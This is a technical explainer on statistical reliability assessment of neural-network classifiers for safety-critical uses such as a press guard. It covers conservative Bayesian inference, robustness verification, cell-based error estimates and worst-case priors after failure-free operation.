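Zhao and colleagues call ε a "lower bound" on the generalisation error, but it is an upper bound, as in their formula, because the network may well label some or all of the uncovered inputs correctly. The condition that the network labels the centres correctly needs a separate check, because a network can be perfectly robust around an input that it mislabels.

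The confidence θ expresses how far the assessor trusts the assumptions. Zhao and colleagues mention that the verification tool may have a bug and that a neighbouring input may have a different true label. For example, an assessor might put the chance of a bug at 2%, of a wrongly assumed label at 3% and of an error in the operational profile at 5%. Even if these errors are related, the chance of at least one is at most 10%, so θ is at least 0.9. The choice of $d$ affects both numbers, because larger regions cover more of the line but are also more likely to include inputs whose true label differs.

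For images, the calculation fails because of the number of dimensions. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset, consists of 784 numbers. Scale each one to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that a tool proves that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 0.1. The verified region is a 784-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. If the tool does this for all 60,000 MNIST training images, and every image is equally likely in use, the cubes cover at most

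$$60{,}000 \times 0.2^{784} \approx 10^{-543}$$

of the input space. So ε is practically 1, and the proofs establish only that the network might fail every time. Covering half of the space would take more than $10^{547}$ cubes.

A uniform profile is an unfair test of the method, because almost every point in that space is random noise that no camera would record. The assessor could instead estimate how often a real image falls inside a verified cube. But an image falls outside a cube if even one pixel differs from the cube's centre by more than 0.1, and moving an arm slightly changes many pixels by more than that. Complete proofs are therefore unlikely to cover much of a camera's operational profile. Dong and colleagues later turned to estimating robustness and failure probability in small cells of the input space.

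### Records of similar products

Manufacturers often argue that a product should be trusted because their earlier ones have worked well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turned this argument into a model for conventional software. In the model, a development process produces fault-free products at some unknown long-run rate. Each earlier product has handled the same number of demands without failure, and the assessor uses these records to learn about that rate.

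In a simplified version, every faulty product has a pfd of 0.001. The assessor starts with a 5% probability that the yield is below 90% and a 10% probability that it is below 99%. After ten products have each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the worst-case probability of a yield below 90% falls to 2.1%. With fifty such products, it falls to 0.05%. But giving the original ten a hundred times as many demands leaves it at 2.1%. A product with a pfd of 0.001 would almost certainly have failed within the first 10,000 demands, so the longer runs add almost no evidence about the process.

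If the assessor states only the 5% probability that the yield is below 90%, no number of clean records reduces that probability. This is because the worst-case prior puts all the belief at 90% or just below, and the records are equally likely in both cases.

Without the assumption about faulty products, a clean record can increase doubt about the process. The assessor must also state a belief about the chance that a product is faulty but still passes all its tests. With one probability statement about this chance and one about the yield, ten flawless products raise the worst-case doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the beliefs allow for a process whose yield is just under 90% and whose faulty products are all reliable enough to pass. Such a process would produce a run of flawless products, so observing that run makes the process more credible.

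Adding a second statement about the yield and a firm ceiling on the chance of a faulty product passing can make the records useful again. In one example, the doubt falls from 5% to 2.1% after ten products and to 0.05% after fifty. The result depends heavily on the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues imagine a manufacturer and a more cautious regulator who both have the records of fifty products. When the manufacturer's ceiling is 0.0095 and the regulator's is 0.0098, their doubts are 0.05% and 0.12%. When the ceilings are 0.0091 and 0.098, the manufacturer's doubt is still 0.05% but the regulator's is 11%.

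Few manufacturers have fifty comparable products. The study's most convincing case is a product line that one team develops with the same methods and similar budgets and deadlines. A larger, more varied collection would be easier to find, but the assessor would have less reason to consider the new product typical of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model could also apply to one product installed at many similar sites, which might be more realistic for an industrial sensor.

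A manufacturer can easily produce fifty apparently similar neural networks by training one architecture from fifty random starting points. These networks would all learn from the same images and labelling mistakes, so if the dataset contained no grey gloves, all fifty might miss them. Their records would show how consistent the training is but provide little evidence about data collection, which is also part of the process. To get that evidence, the manufacturer would have to repeat the whole process, including collecting and labelling the images, and then observe each network in use. Records of an earlier version of the same network may be more relevant, but using them requires assumptions about how the change affected the network.

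### Safety monitors and generalisation bounds

A simple safety monitor can support a stronger prior than the network it protects. Zhao and colleagues base part of their argument for self-driving vehicles on subsystems that only have to bring the car to a safe stop and may not need machine learning. For a starting value of θ, the assessor can take the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and reduce it somewhat for doubts about the records. Simulated operation without failure can then raise θ.

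This θ applies to the protected system, not to the network. If an assessor is 90% sure that the press guard's backup monitor stops the press after every miss, they can be at least 90% sure that the protected system has a pfd of zero, but they have learned nothing about how often the network misses people. The monitor also needs its own way of detecting danger, such as a light curtain, because a conventional program that could reliably recognise an arm in the camera's image would make the network unnecessary.

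Another possible source is a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits a network's error on new inputs after training. Zhao and colleagues refer to studies of such bounds but don't work one through. A simple textbook version shows the difficulty. Suppose that a network labels all its training images correctly, and that these are independent draws from the operational profile. To guarantee an error of at most ε with probability $1-\delta$, the number of training images must be at least

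$$\frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. For ε = 0.001, the theorem therefore requires about 22 billion images. Tighter bounds exist that use more information about the trained network.

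Even a tighter bound would not give θ directly, because $1-\delta$ is a classical confidence over repeated draws of the training set, while θ is a Bayesian confidence. The assessor also has to justify the assumption that the training images follow the operational profile, and developers often break it deliberately by collecting extra examples of rare situations.

### Putting a number on θ

Someone has to turn this evidence into a probability. Bishop and colleagues regard a continuing role for expert judgement as inevitable, because so much of the uncertainty concerns what people know about the system. Salako and Muhammad describe how formal elicitation can make that judgement more disciplined. An interviewer might describe several possible failure records and ask how surprised the expert would be by each. Formal elicitation has precedents in other fields, including NUREG-1150, an American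 study of nuclear risk that used it where data were insufficient. It is meant to make the experts' reasoning open to inspection and less prone to bias, not to uncover a true value of θ that they already know.

Research on expert judgement supports Strigini and Povyakalo's doubts about experts in critical software. Wright, Bolger and Rowe review this research in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* and conclude that experts often make invalid probability judgements when they lack relevant background data or feedback on outcomes. Developers of critical neural networks usually lack both the data and the feedback.

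Testing the experts helps in fields where it is possible. In structured expert judgement, analysts ask experts about quantities whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn, then give more weight to those who answer accurately and informatively. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed the answers of 530 experts to 580 such questions. Combining the experts' best guesses with equal weights was the least accurate method. Combining their full probability distributions equally and taking the median improved the predictions by 46%, and weighting the experts by their performance raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, so reputation is a poor substitute for testing.

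An assessor of the press guard could use the same approach and ask developers to predict how many of the next 5,000 labelled images from a new factory a network will get wrong. This would adequately test their judgement of ordinary error rates, but people who are accurate about an error rate of 1% may not be accurate about one of 0.01%. Checking their accuracy at 0.01% would take tens of thousands of fresh demands, and an assessor who had that many for the press guard would have little need for the experts' opinion.

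The lack of justification for θ is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Zhao and colleagues propose collecting data on the development process, such as how often verification tools give wrong results. They also argue that every safety case depends on somebody's confidence in its claims, so the difficulty isn't unique to their framework. That is fair, but it doesn't justify choosing 90% over 70%. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad still listed how best to obtain partial priors from varied evidence as an open question. One of their suggestions is to let the assessor give a range of probabilities instead of an exact one.

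Until there is a better method, the assessor can at least calculate how much the choice of θ matters. In the earlier example, where θ was 0.9 and ε was 0.0001, the worst-case confidence in the bound of 0.001 was 98.2% after 2,000 successes. A θ of 0.7 would give 93.4%, and a θ of 0.5 would give 85.8%. Starting from 0.5, the guard would need about 4,440 successes to reach 98.2%, which means four more months of testing at twenty entries a day. The evidence used to set θ also has to be separate from those successes, because counting the same test results twice would overstate the confidence they provide.

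## Estimate the pfd from robustness tests and the operational profile

Complete proofs of robustness cover too few of a camera's images to give a useful bound on the pfd, because the calculation assumes that the network may fail on everything outside the proved regions. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) replaces that assumption with sampling. Its reliability assessment model divides the input space into small cells and estimates how often inputs fall in each cell during operation and how often the network is wrong on them. Dong and colleagues developed the model further and used it in their safety argument for the underwater robot.

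Zhao and colleagues call the error rate inside a cell its unastuteness, meaning the probability that the network mislabels an input drawn from that cell according to the operational profile. The term distinguishes this error rate from a lack of robustness. A press guard that labelled every image "clear" would be perfectly robust, but its unastuteness would be 1 in every cell whose images show a person.

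If $w_i$ is the probability that a demand falls in cell $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the cell's unastuteness and $m$ is the number of cells, then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \lambda_i$$

This holds if each image is one demand and every wrong label is a failure. An assessor can exclude false alarms by counting only missed people in $\lambda_i$.

### A guard with three cells

Suppose the guard takes one image per entry and its images fall into only three cells: bright, dim and glare from a window. The assessor has 2,000 logged images from operation and tests the network on 10,000 random inputs in each cell.

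| Cell | Images in the log | $w_i$ | Errors in 10,000 tests | $\lambda_i$ | $w_i\lambda_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1,800 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dim | 160 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| Glare | 40 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.00040 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1 | | | 0.00057 |

The log and the tests are only samples, so both factors are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent, which gives

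$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pfd}] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\text{pfd}] = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[w_i] + \mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a proportion $q$ estimated from $N$ samples is about $q(1-q)/N$. For the glare cell this is 0.0000098 for $w_i$ and 0.000002 for $\lambda_i$. Adding up the terms for all three cells gives a standard deviation of about 0.00012 for the pfd. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is $0.00057 + 1.96 \times 0.00012$, or about 0.0008.

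The glare cell receives 2% of the demands but produces 70% of the expected failures, so improving the network there would help most. But more tests would be most useful in the bright cell, which accounts for 60% of the variance because so many demands fall there.

The variance formula fails when the network passes every test in a cell. If the bright cell had produced no errors, its estimated unastuteness and the variance of that estimate would both be zero, as if the assessor knew the network to be perfect there. By the classical calculation, 10,000 tests without an error show, with 97.5% confidence, only that the cell's unastuteness is below about 0.00037, so the cell could still add 0.00033 to the pfd. A good network will pass every test in many cells, so an assessor of a critical system needs an estimator that can handle such cells.

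### Choosing the cells and their labels

Nobody can label 10,000 inputs per cell by hand, so the model gives each cell a single true label. This works if the cells are smaller than the gap between inputs whose true labels differ. Zhao and colleagues rely on work by Yang and colleagues, who found such a gap in real image datasets. Half of that gap was typically three to seven times the size of the perturbations that robustness researchers use.

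Zhao and colleagues' running example is a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points on a unit square. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. They estimated a separation of 0.004013 between the classes from the distances between differently labelled points, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. A new labelled point lowers this estimate if it lies closer to the other class than any earlier point did, but it cannot raise the estimate. They advise dividing the space again if the estimate changes significantly.

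A cell that contains labelled points takes their label if they agree. If they disagree, the cell straddles a boundary, and the model sets the cell's unastuteness to 1. In a cell without labelled points, the network itself labels random samples, and the majority answer becomes the true label. This assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell.

The majority vote can hide the most dangerous failures. Suppose a cell contains only unlabelled images of grey gloves, and the network answers "clear" to them all. The vote then treats "clear" as the true label, so the estimated unastuteness is 0, although the real value is 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such failure regions exist. They suggest finding these regions and paying people to label samples from them, but they leave open how to find them.

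### Estimating the operational profile

The estimate also depends on how well the assessor knows what the network will encounter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key requirement when engineers define a system's operating conditions. Zhao and colleagues estimate this distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded input and adds up the bumps. If each input is a single number and the log contains $M$ of them, $X_1$ to $X_M$, the estimated density is

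$$\hat{O}_p(x) = \frac{1}{Mh}\sum_{j=1}^{M} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. Very narrow bumps give almost no probability to anything the log doesn't contain, while very wide ones blur common and rare inputs together. The density at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's volume, approximates $w_i$. To find the variance, the assessor draws new logs of the same size at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate changes from one to the next.

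The recorded inputs don't need labels, so they take much less work to prepare than test data. They can come from earlier installations or simulations, and experts can adjust the proportions. But they have to follow the operational profile, which often rules out the training set. For example, if a press guard was trained on equal numbers of "person" and "clear" images, using those images as the recorded inputs would imply that somebody is in the press half the time.

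Counting demands in broad categories is simpler than fitting a density to individual images. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems made of several language-model agents, dividing tasks by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the available evidence. It uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes the total weight $s$ of the prior but not how that weight is spread over the categories. If $m_i$ of the $M$ logged demands fall in category $i$, the model gives a range instead of a single value:

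$$\frac{m_i}{M+s} \leq w_i \leq \frac{m_i+s}{M+s}$$

With $s = 2$ and the guard's log of 2,000 images, the share of demands with glare lies between 2.0% and 2.1%. A kind of demand that never appeared in the log could still make up to 0.1% of demands. If the guard failed on every such demand, its pfd could rise from 0.00057 to about 0.0016, above the required bound of 0.001.

Operational records also have gaps. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that important groups of tasks may be sparse and that users' feedback may be selective. It cites the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The average is 84% with four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and 62% with the proportions reversed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues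 also varied the mix and found that the inferred reliability changed substantially, though their mixes were illustrative, not measured.

### Handling images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can test every cell in an image's pixel space. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each image by a few numbers and to rebuild it from them. They use 8 numbers for the MNIST digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They then divide this smaller space, called the latent space, into cells, estimate the operational profile there and rank the cells by how often inputs fall in them during operation.

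The assessor goes back to pixel space to test robustness, because robustness concerns changes to the image itself. The assessor takes many samples from each of the most visited latent cells, tests small regions of pixel space around the corresponding images, and averages the error rates.

Errors may be very rare inside each region, and simple random sampling would need millions of inputs to find a one-in-a-million error. Zhao and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches such errors in stages. It keeps the randomly changed inputs that bring the network closest to a wrong label, varies them further and repeats. If one sample in a hundred passes each of three stages, the estimated error rate is one in a million. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to this kind of measurement. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises existing methods for relying on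 approximations that may overlook critical failures and so overestimate robustness. It instead uses hypothesis tests that give a statistical guarantee on the estimate.

If a tool can complete a proof for a cell, the proof can replace sampling there. If the tool proves that the network labels 70% of the cell correctly, the assessor can set the cell's unastuteness to 0.3. Zhao and colleagues write that it can be set to the proportion the proof covers, which would be 0.7, but the conservative value is the proportion the proof doesn't cover.

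The assessor also needs a value for the untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of operation and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. That assumption adds 0.01 to the pfd, ten times the 0.001 allowed for the press guard. To support a bound of 0.001, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.9% of operation, even if the network made no errors in them. Applying the tested cells' average error rate to the rest gives a lower pfd but assumes that the network does as well on rare inputs as on common ones.

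### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tried the model on the Siemens data, two synthetic datasets of points and the two image datasets. The last column shows how long a machine would take to test the cells one after another.

| Dataset | Test error | Average cell unastuteness | Estimated pfd | Cells tested | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 62,500 | 42 minutes |
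| Sparse synthetic points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 62,500 | 31 minutes |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 250,000 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | 170,000 | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | 23,000 | 43 hours |

For the Siemens points, the estimated pfd is higher than the average unastuteness because inputs in operation often fall near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. The estimate accounts for this by weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it.

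Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 for the Siemens network and an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, but with that variance their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088. The reported bound adds 1.96 times the variance instead of 1.96 times its square root, so the variance column may contain standard deviations.

Both bounds are well below the network's test error of 0.018. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same quantity as the model, so an upper bound should rarely fall so far below it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low unastuteness to the network's robustness. Another likely cause is that the network itself supplies the labels in cells without data, so the model can't detect the network's consistent mistakes there. The synthetic results fit this explanation, since the estimate is about a tenth of the test error when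 data are sparse and more cells are empty, but about two thirds when data are dense. In a safety case, underestimating the pfd is more dangerous than overestimating it.

With the image datasets, the average unastuteness is higher than the test error because the networks mislabel many slightly altered images. Zhao and colleagues give no variance for these estimates. Dong and colleagues later reported estimates of 0.000474 for MNIST and 0.315 for CIFAR-10, from classifiers with the same or nearly the same test errors. Their MNIST estimate is 77 times lower than the 2021 estimate. A difference that large must come mainly from how the assessor builds the estimate, and a confidence interval that reflects only sampling error doesn't account for it.

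Dong and colleagues also applied the model to vision components in a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle. These case studies show that engineers can carry out the procedure on a robot. However, they only plot the estimated error rates for both vehicles, so another team has no stated number to try to reproduce.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Zhao and colleagues set out six assumptions, shown here with ways in which each could fail for a press guard.

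| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The estimates of all $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are independent | One mistaken labelling rule affects thousands of cells |
| Inputs with different true labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal it | A fingertip at the edge of the frame changes only a few pixels |
| The dataset follows the operational profile | The log contains no night shifts |
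| All inputs in a cell have the same true label | The cells are larger than the real gap between classes |
| In every cell, the network is better than random guessing | It misses every grey glove |
| Inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed | Real images differ in lighting and posture, not in random pixel noise |

Independence matters more as the number of cells grows, because independent errors partly cancel out. In the three-cell example, the upper bound would rise from 0.0008 to about 0.0009 if the errors all went in the same direction. With 62,500 cells that contribute equally to the uncertainty, the standard deviation would be 250 times larger if the errors all went in the same direction than if they were independent.

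The assumption of uniform inputs limits how much the extra tests can contribute. Zhao and colleagues say the model adds test cases around each labelled image, which saves human labelling. But 10,000 noisy versions of one photograph of an arm provide little evidence about other arms, so an assessor can't count them as 10,000 fresh demands. Zhao and colleagues note that the distribution within a cell should reflect natural variations such as lighting, and they list finding that distribution as an unsolved difficulty.

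### From an estimate to θ and ε

Despite these weaknesses, the model can inform a conservative Bayesian assessment. Zhao and colleagues present it as a source of the prior knowledge that they needed in their vehicle study but didn't show how to obtain. In the three-cell example, the simplest choice would be to set ε to the upper bound of 0.0008 and θ to 0.975.

That value of θ would be too high. The 97.5% is a classical confidence, not a degree of belief, and it doesn't account for doubt about the model's assumptions. Suppose the assessor is 85% sure that the assumptions are close enough to the truth, and would accept the 97.5% as a degree of belief if they were. Then θ is at least $0.85 \times 0.975$, or about 0.83. The 85% is a judgement that the assessor can't get from further robustness tests.

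Using the model's whole normal distribution as the prior would bring back the complete prior that CBI is meant to avoid. Its precise shape would come from the sampling formula, not from anything the assessor knows.

In Salako and Muhammad's approach, engineers derive the target ε from the system's safety requirements. The assessor then judges the probability θ that the network has met the target, based on robustness analyses, independent tests and the quality of the development process. The cell estimate influences only θ. If the target for the press guard were 0.0001, an estimate of 0.00057 would be evidence that the developers had missed it, so the assessor would have to lower θ or choose a weaker target.

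Successful operation raises confidence in the required bound less when the target ε is close to that bound. With θ = 0.83 and ε = 0.0008, 2,000 successes raise the worst-case confidence in the bound of 0.001 to only 88%. With the same θ and ε = 0.0001, they raise it to 97%.

Reducing all the cells to one pair of numbers also discards information about where the network fails. Salako and Muhammad describe a comparison by Popov, who assessed self-driving vehicles with and without accounting for their operating modes. The CBI results that ignored the modes were not always conservative compared with the more detailed analysis. An assessor who knows that glare causes most of the guard's failures should therefore keep that knowledge in the assessment.

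## Compute the worst-case prediction after failure-free operation

Suppose the press guard has handled 1,000 entries without missing anybody. Before those entries, the assessor was 90% confident that the guard's pfd was at most 0.0001. The required bound is 0.001. The table shows the posterior confidence in the required bound for five priors consistent with the assessor's belief.

| Prior | Confidence in the bound after 1,000 successes |
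|---|---|
| 90% at 0.0001, 10% at 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| 90% at 0.0001, 10% at 0.002 | 98.4% |
| 90% at 0.0001, 5% at 0.0005, 5% just above 0.001 | 97.9% |
| 90% at 0, 10% just above 0.001 | 96.1% |
| 90% at 0.0001, 10% just above 0.001 | 95.7% |

The last row is the worst case. The record affects the result only through the likelihood, $(1-\text{pfd})^n$, which falls as the pfd rises. Of all good guards (pfd up to 0.0001), one with a pfd of exactly 0.0001 is the least likely to produce 1,000 successes, and of all guards that break the requirement, one with a pfd just above 0.001 is the most likely to. Confidence is therefore lowest when good and bad guards have these pfds.

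A pfd between 0.0001 and 0.001 meets the bound, so the worst prior gives that range no probability. A pfd of exactly 0.001 would also meet it, so the other 10% has to lie slightly higher. The 95.7% is therefore a limit that the confidence approaches as that 10% moves down towards 0.001.

Robust Bayesian analysis, the wider field to which CBI belongs, would also calculate the best prediction any allowed prior gives. For the guard this is 100%, because the doubtful 10% could all lie below 0.001. CBI omits the best case because the assessor only has to decide whether the worst case is acceptable.

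### Why a few points are enough

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that a more complicated prior can't give a lower posterior confidence. For any prior that agrees with the assessor's belief, they divide the possible pfds into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to the required bound, and above the bound. Within each range, only the average likelihood affects the posterior confidence. Some pfd in the range has exactly that likelihood, so moving all the range's probability to that pfd doesn't change the confidence.

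This leaves a prior with three points. Zhao and colleagues then show that moving probability from the middle point to the highest one always lowers the confidence, so the worst prior puts no probability in the middle range. Finally, they vary the two remaining points within their ranges to find where the confidence is lowest.

In 2025, Salako and Muhammad proved a similar result for future reliability. However many pfd intervals the assessor assigns probabilities to, some prior with one point in each interval produces the worst case. This reduces the search through infinitely many priors to a search for one point per interval.

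Nobody believes that a network's pfd must be either 0.0001 or just above 0.001. In 2015, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens if the assessor rules out priors that are concentrated on a few points. Their assessor is 50% sure that a program is fault-free and thinks there is a 1% chance that its pfd exceeds 0.001. After 100,000 successes, the worst-case confidence that the program is fault-free is only 50.5%. If the assessor's belief about the pfd of a faulty program must follow a smooth, single-peaked curve from the beta family, the worst case is 96.4%. The test results are the same in both cases, so only the assumed shape explains the difference. Zhao and colleagues consider it legitimate to exclude shapes that no reasonable assessor would hold, provided the assessor does so before seeing the tests. They chose the beta family only as an illustration, and an assessor who used it would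 need to justify that choice.

### Confidence in the required bound

For any values of θ and ε, and a required bound above ε, the worst-case posterior confidence after $n$ successes and no failures is

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq p_{req} \mid n \text{ successes}) \geq \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_{req})^n}$$

The same result is easier to use as odds, meaning the probability that the guard meets the bound divided by the probability that it doesn't:

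$$\text{worst-case odds} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p_{req}}\right)^n$$

The press guard starts with odds of 9 to 1, and every 1,000 successes multiply the odds by about 2.5. After the first 1,000 successes, the odds are about 22 to 1, which is the 95.7% in the table.

To find how many successes the guard needs for a target confidence $c$, the assessor sets the odds to $c/(1-c)$ and solves for $n$:

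$$n \geq \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p_{req}}}$$

With ε = 0.0001, a bound of 0.001 and a target of 95%, the results are as follows.

| Prior confidence θ | Successes needed | Time at twenty entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 6 weeks |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 5½ months |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 9½ months |
| Classical test, no prior | 2,995 | 5 months |

A conservative Bayesian assessment can therefore take longer than a classical test. With these numbers, it is shorter only if the assessor starts with more than about 56% confidence that the guard has met its target. An assessor who starts with 10% has to allow for a prior that gives the guard a 90% chance of breaking the requirement, and many of the successes are needed to outweigh that chance. This compares only the length of the tests, because classical and Bayesian confidence mean different things.

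Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Their example is a car that its developers aimed to make a hundred times safer than human drivers. Suppose they want 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. With 90% prior confidence that the developers succeeded, the car needs 69 million miles without a fatality. With 10% it needs 476 million, and a classical test needs 275 million. They also plot a less demanding case, for vehicles such as those that inspect offshore rigs, with the same ε and bound as the press guard. The distances in that case are feasible.

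The number of successes needed also depends on how far ε is below the required bound. With θ = 0.9, lowering ε from 0.0001 to zero reduces the number only from 830 to 747, but raising it to 0.0005 increases the number to 1,494, and raising it to 0.0009 increases it to about 7,470. A guard with a pfd of 0.0009 is almost as likely to produce a clean record as one with a pfd just above 0.001, so a clean record is only weak evidence for one over the other. If ε equals the bound, the worst-case confidence stays at θ however long the test lasts.

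### Bounds stricter than ε

No amount of successful testing supports a bound below ε. Suppose the factory later requires the guard to have a pfd of at most 0.00005. The assessor's 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001 allows a prior that puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001 and no probability on lower values, so the worst-case confidence in the stricter bound is zero. A million successes would not change this, even though a guard with a pfd of 0.0001 would almost never achieve them.

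Bishop and colleagues concede that this is more pessimistic than a real expert would be. Most experts who saw a very long clean record would conclude that the pfd was extremely small. To reflect that, the assessor has to state a belief about smaller pfds before the test begins. For example, the assessor of the guard might add 50% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.00001. The worst prior then puts 50% at 0.00001, 40% just above 0.00005 and 10% just above 0.0001. About 68,200 successes, or over nine years at twenty entries a day, would give 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.00005.

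The additional belief also needs justification, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

### The chance of a run without failure

Future reliability has a different worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo worked it out for an assessor who gives a program probability θ of being fault-free and says nothing about its pfd if it isn't. If a faulty program had a single known pfd, $q$, the probability of $t$ more successes after $n$ successes would be

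$$R = \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n+t}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^{n}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the record so far, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by $t$ more successes. The table shows how the prediction depends on $q$ for θ = 0.5, with 1,000 successes observed and 1,000 demands to come.

| pfd if faulty, $q$ | Chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000 | Probability of fault-freeness after the record | Chance that the next 1,000 all succeed |
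|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 52.5% | 0.955 |
| 0.0005 | 0.606 | 62.2% | 0.851 |
| 0.00088 | 0.415 | 70.7% | 0.828 |
| 0.005 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 1 |

A program with a very small pfd will probably survive the next 1,000 demands too, while one with a large pfd would almost certainly have failed already. The most dangerous pfd is in between, where a faulty program has a fair chance of passing the first 1,000 demands and then failing.

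Strigini and Povyakalo use Hölder's inequality to show that spreading the belief over several values of $q$ can't make the prediction worse. If the average of $(1-\text{pfd})^n$ over the faulty part of the prior is $s$, the average of $(1-\text{pfd})^{n+t}$ is at least $s^{(n+t)/n}$. It equals that minimum when all the probability is at the point where $(1-\text{pfd})^n = s$. Moving the probability there therefore leaves the denominator of $R$ unchanged and makes the numerator as small as possible.

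It remains to find the worst single point. Writing $y$ for $(1-q)^n$, the chance that a faulty program passes the observed demands, gives

$$R = \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,y^{1+t/n}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,y}$$

This equals 1 at both $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ and is lower in between. Setting its derivative to zero shows that at the minimum

$$R = \left(1+\frac{t}{n}\right) y^{t/n}$$

and combining the two equations gives $y$. For $t = n$ they reduce to a quadratic equation, whose solution is

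$$R_{\min} = \frac{2\sqrt{\theta}}{1+\sqrt{\theta}}$$

or 0.828 for θ = 0.5 and 0.974 for θ = 0.9. The worst case depends on $n$ and $t$ only through their ratio, so it is the same for 100 successes followed by 100 demands as for a million followed by a million.

| Future demands per observed success, $t/n$ | Worst case for θ = 0.5 | Worst case for θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.974 |
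| 10 | 0.596 | 0.927 |

Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to a safety system in a car model. The middle row gives the chance that the whole fleet, after a year without a failure of that system, will run for another year without one if the fleet stays the same size. The top row covers a protection system that passes 1,000 tests and then faces 100 demands in its lifetime. If the assessor was 90% sure before the tests that the system was fault-free, the probability that it handles all 100 demands is at least 0.996.

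As the future period grows, the worst-case prediction falls towards θ. Only a fault-free program is certain to survive an unlimited number of demands, and under the worst prior for a long future period, the probability of fault-freeness stays close to its prior value.

### When the network is unlikely to be fault-free

An assessor can rarely justify much confidence that an image classifier is fault-free. In their neural-network framework, Zhao and colleagues therefore use the same model with confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε. The worst prior now puts θ at ε instead of zero, and the rest at some higher value that the calculation has to find. Taking the common factor out of the numerator and denominator gives

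$$R_{\min}(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^t \times R_{\min}(0)$$

where $R_{\min}(0)$ is the worst case for fault-freeness with the same θ, $n$ and $t$. The assessor can read it from the previous table and multiply it by the chance that a network with a pfd of exactly ε survives the next $t$ demands.

For example, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the guard's pfd is at most 0.0001, and the guard has handled 10,000 entries without a miss. The chance that it handles the next 1,000 without a miss is at least $0.905 \times 0.996$, or about 0.901. No amount of testing can raise this worst case above 0.905. With 100,000 successes instead of 10,000, it would rise only from 0.901 to 0.904.

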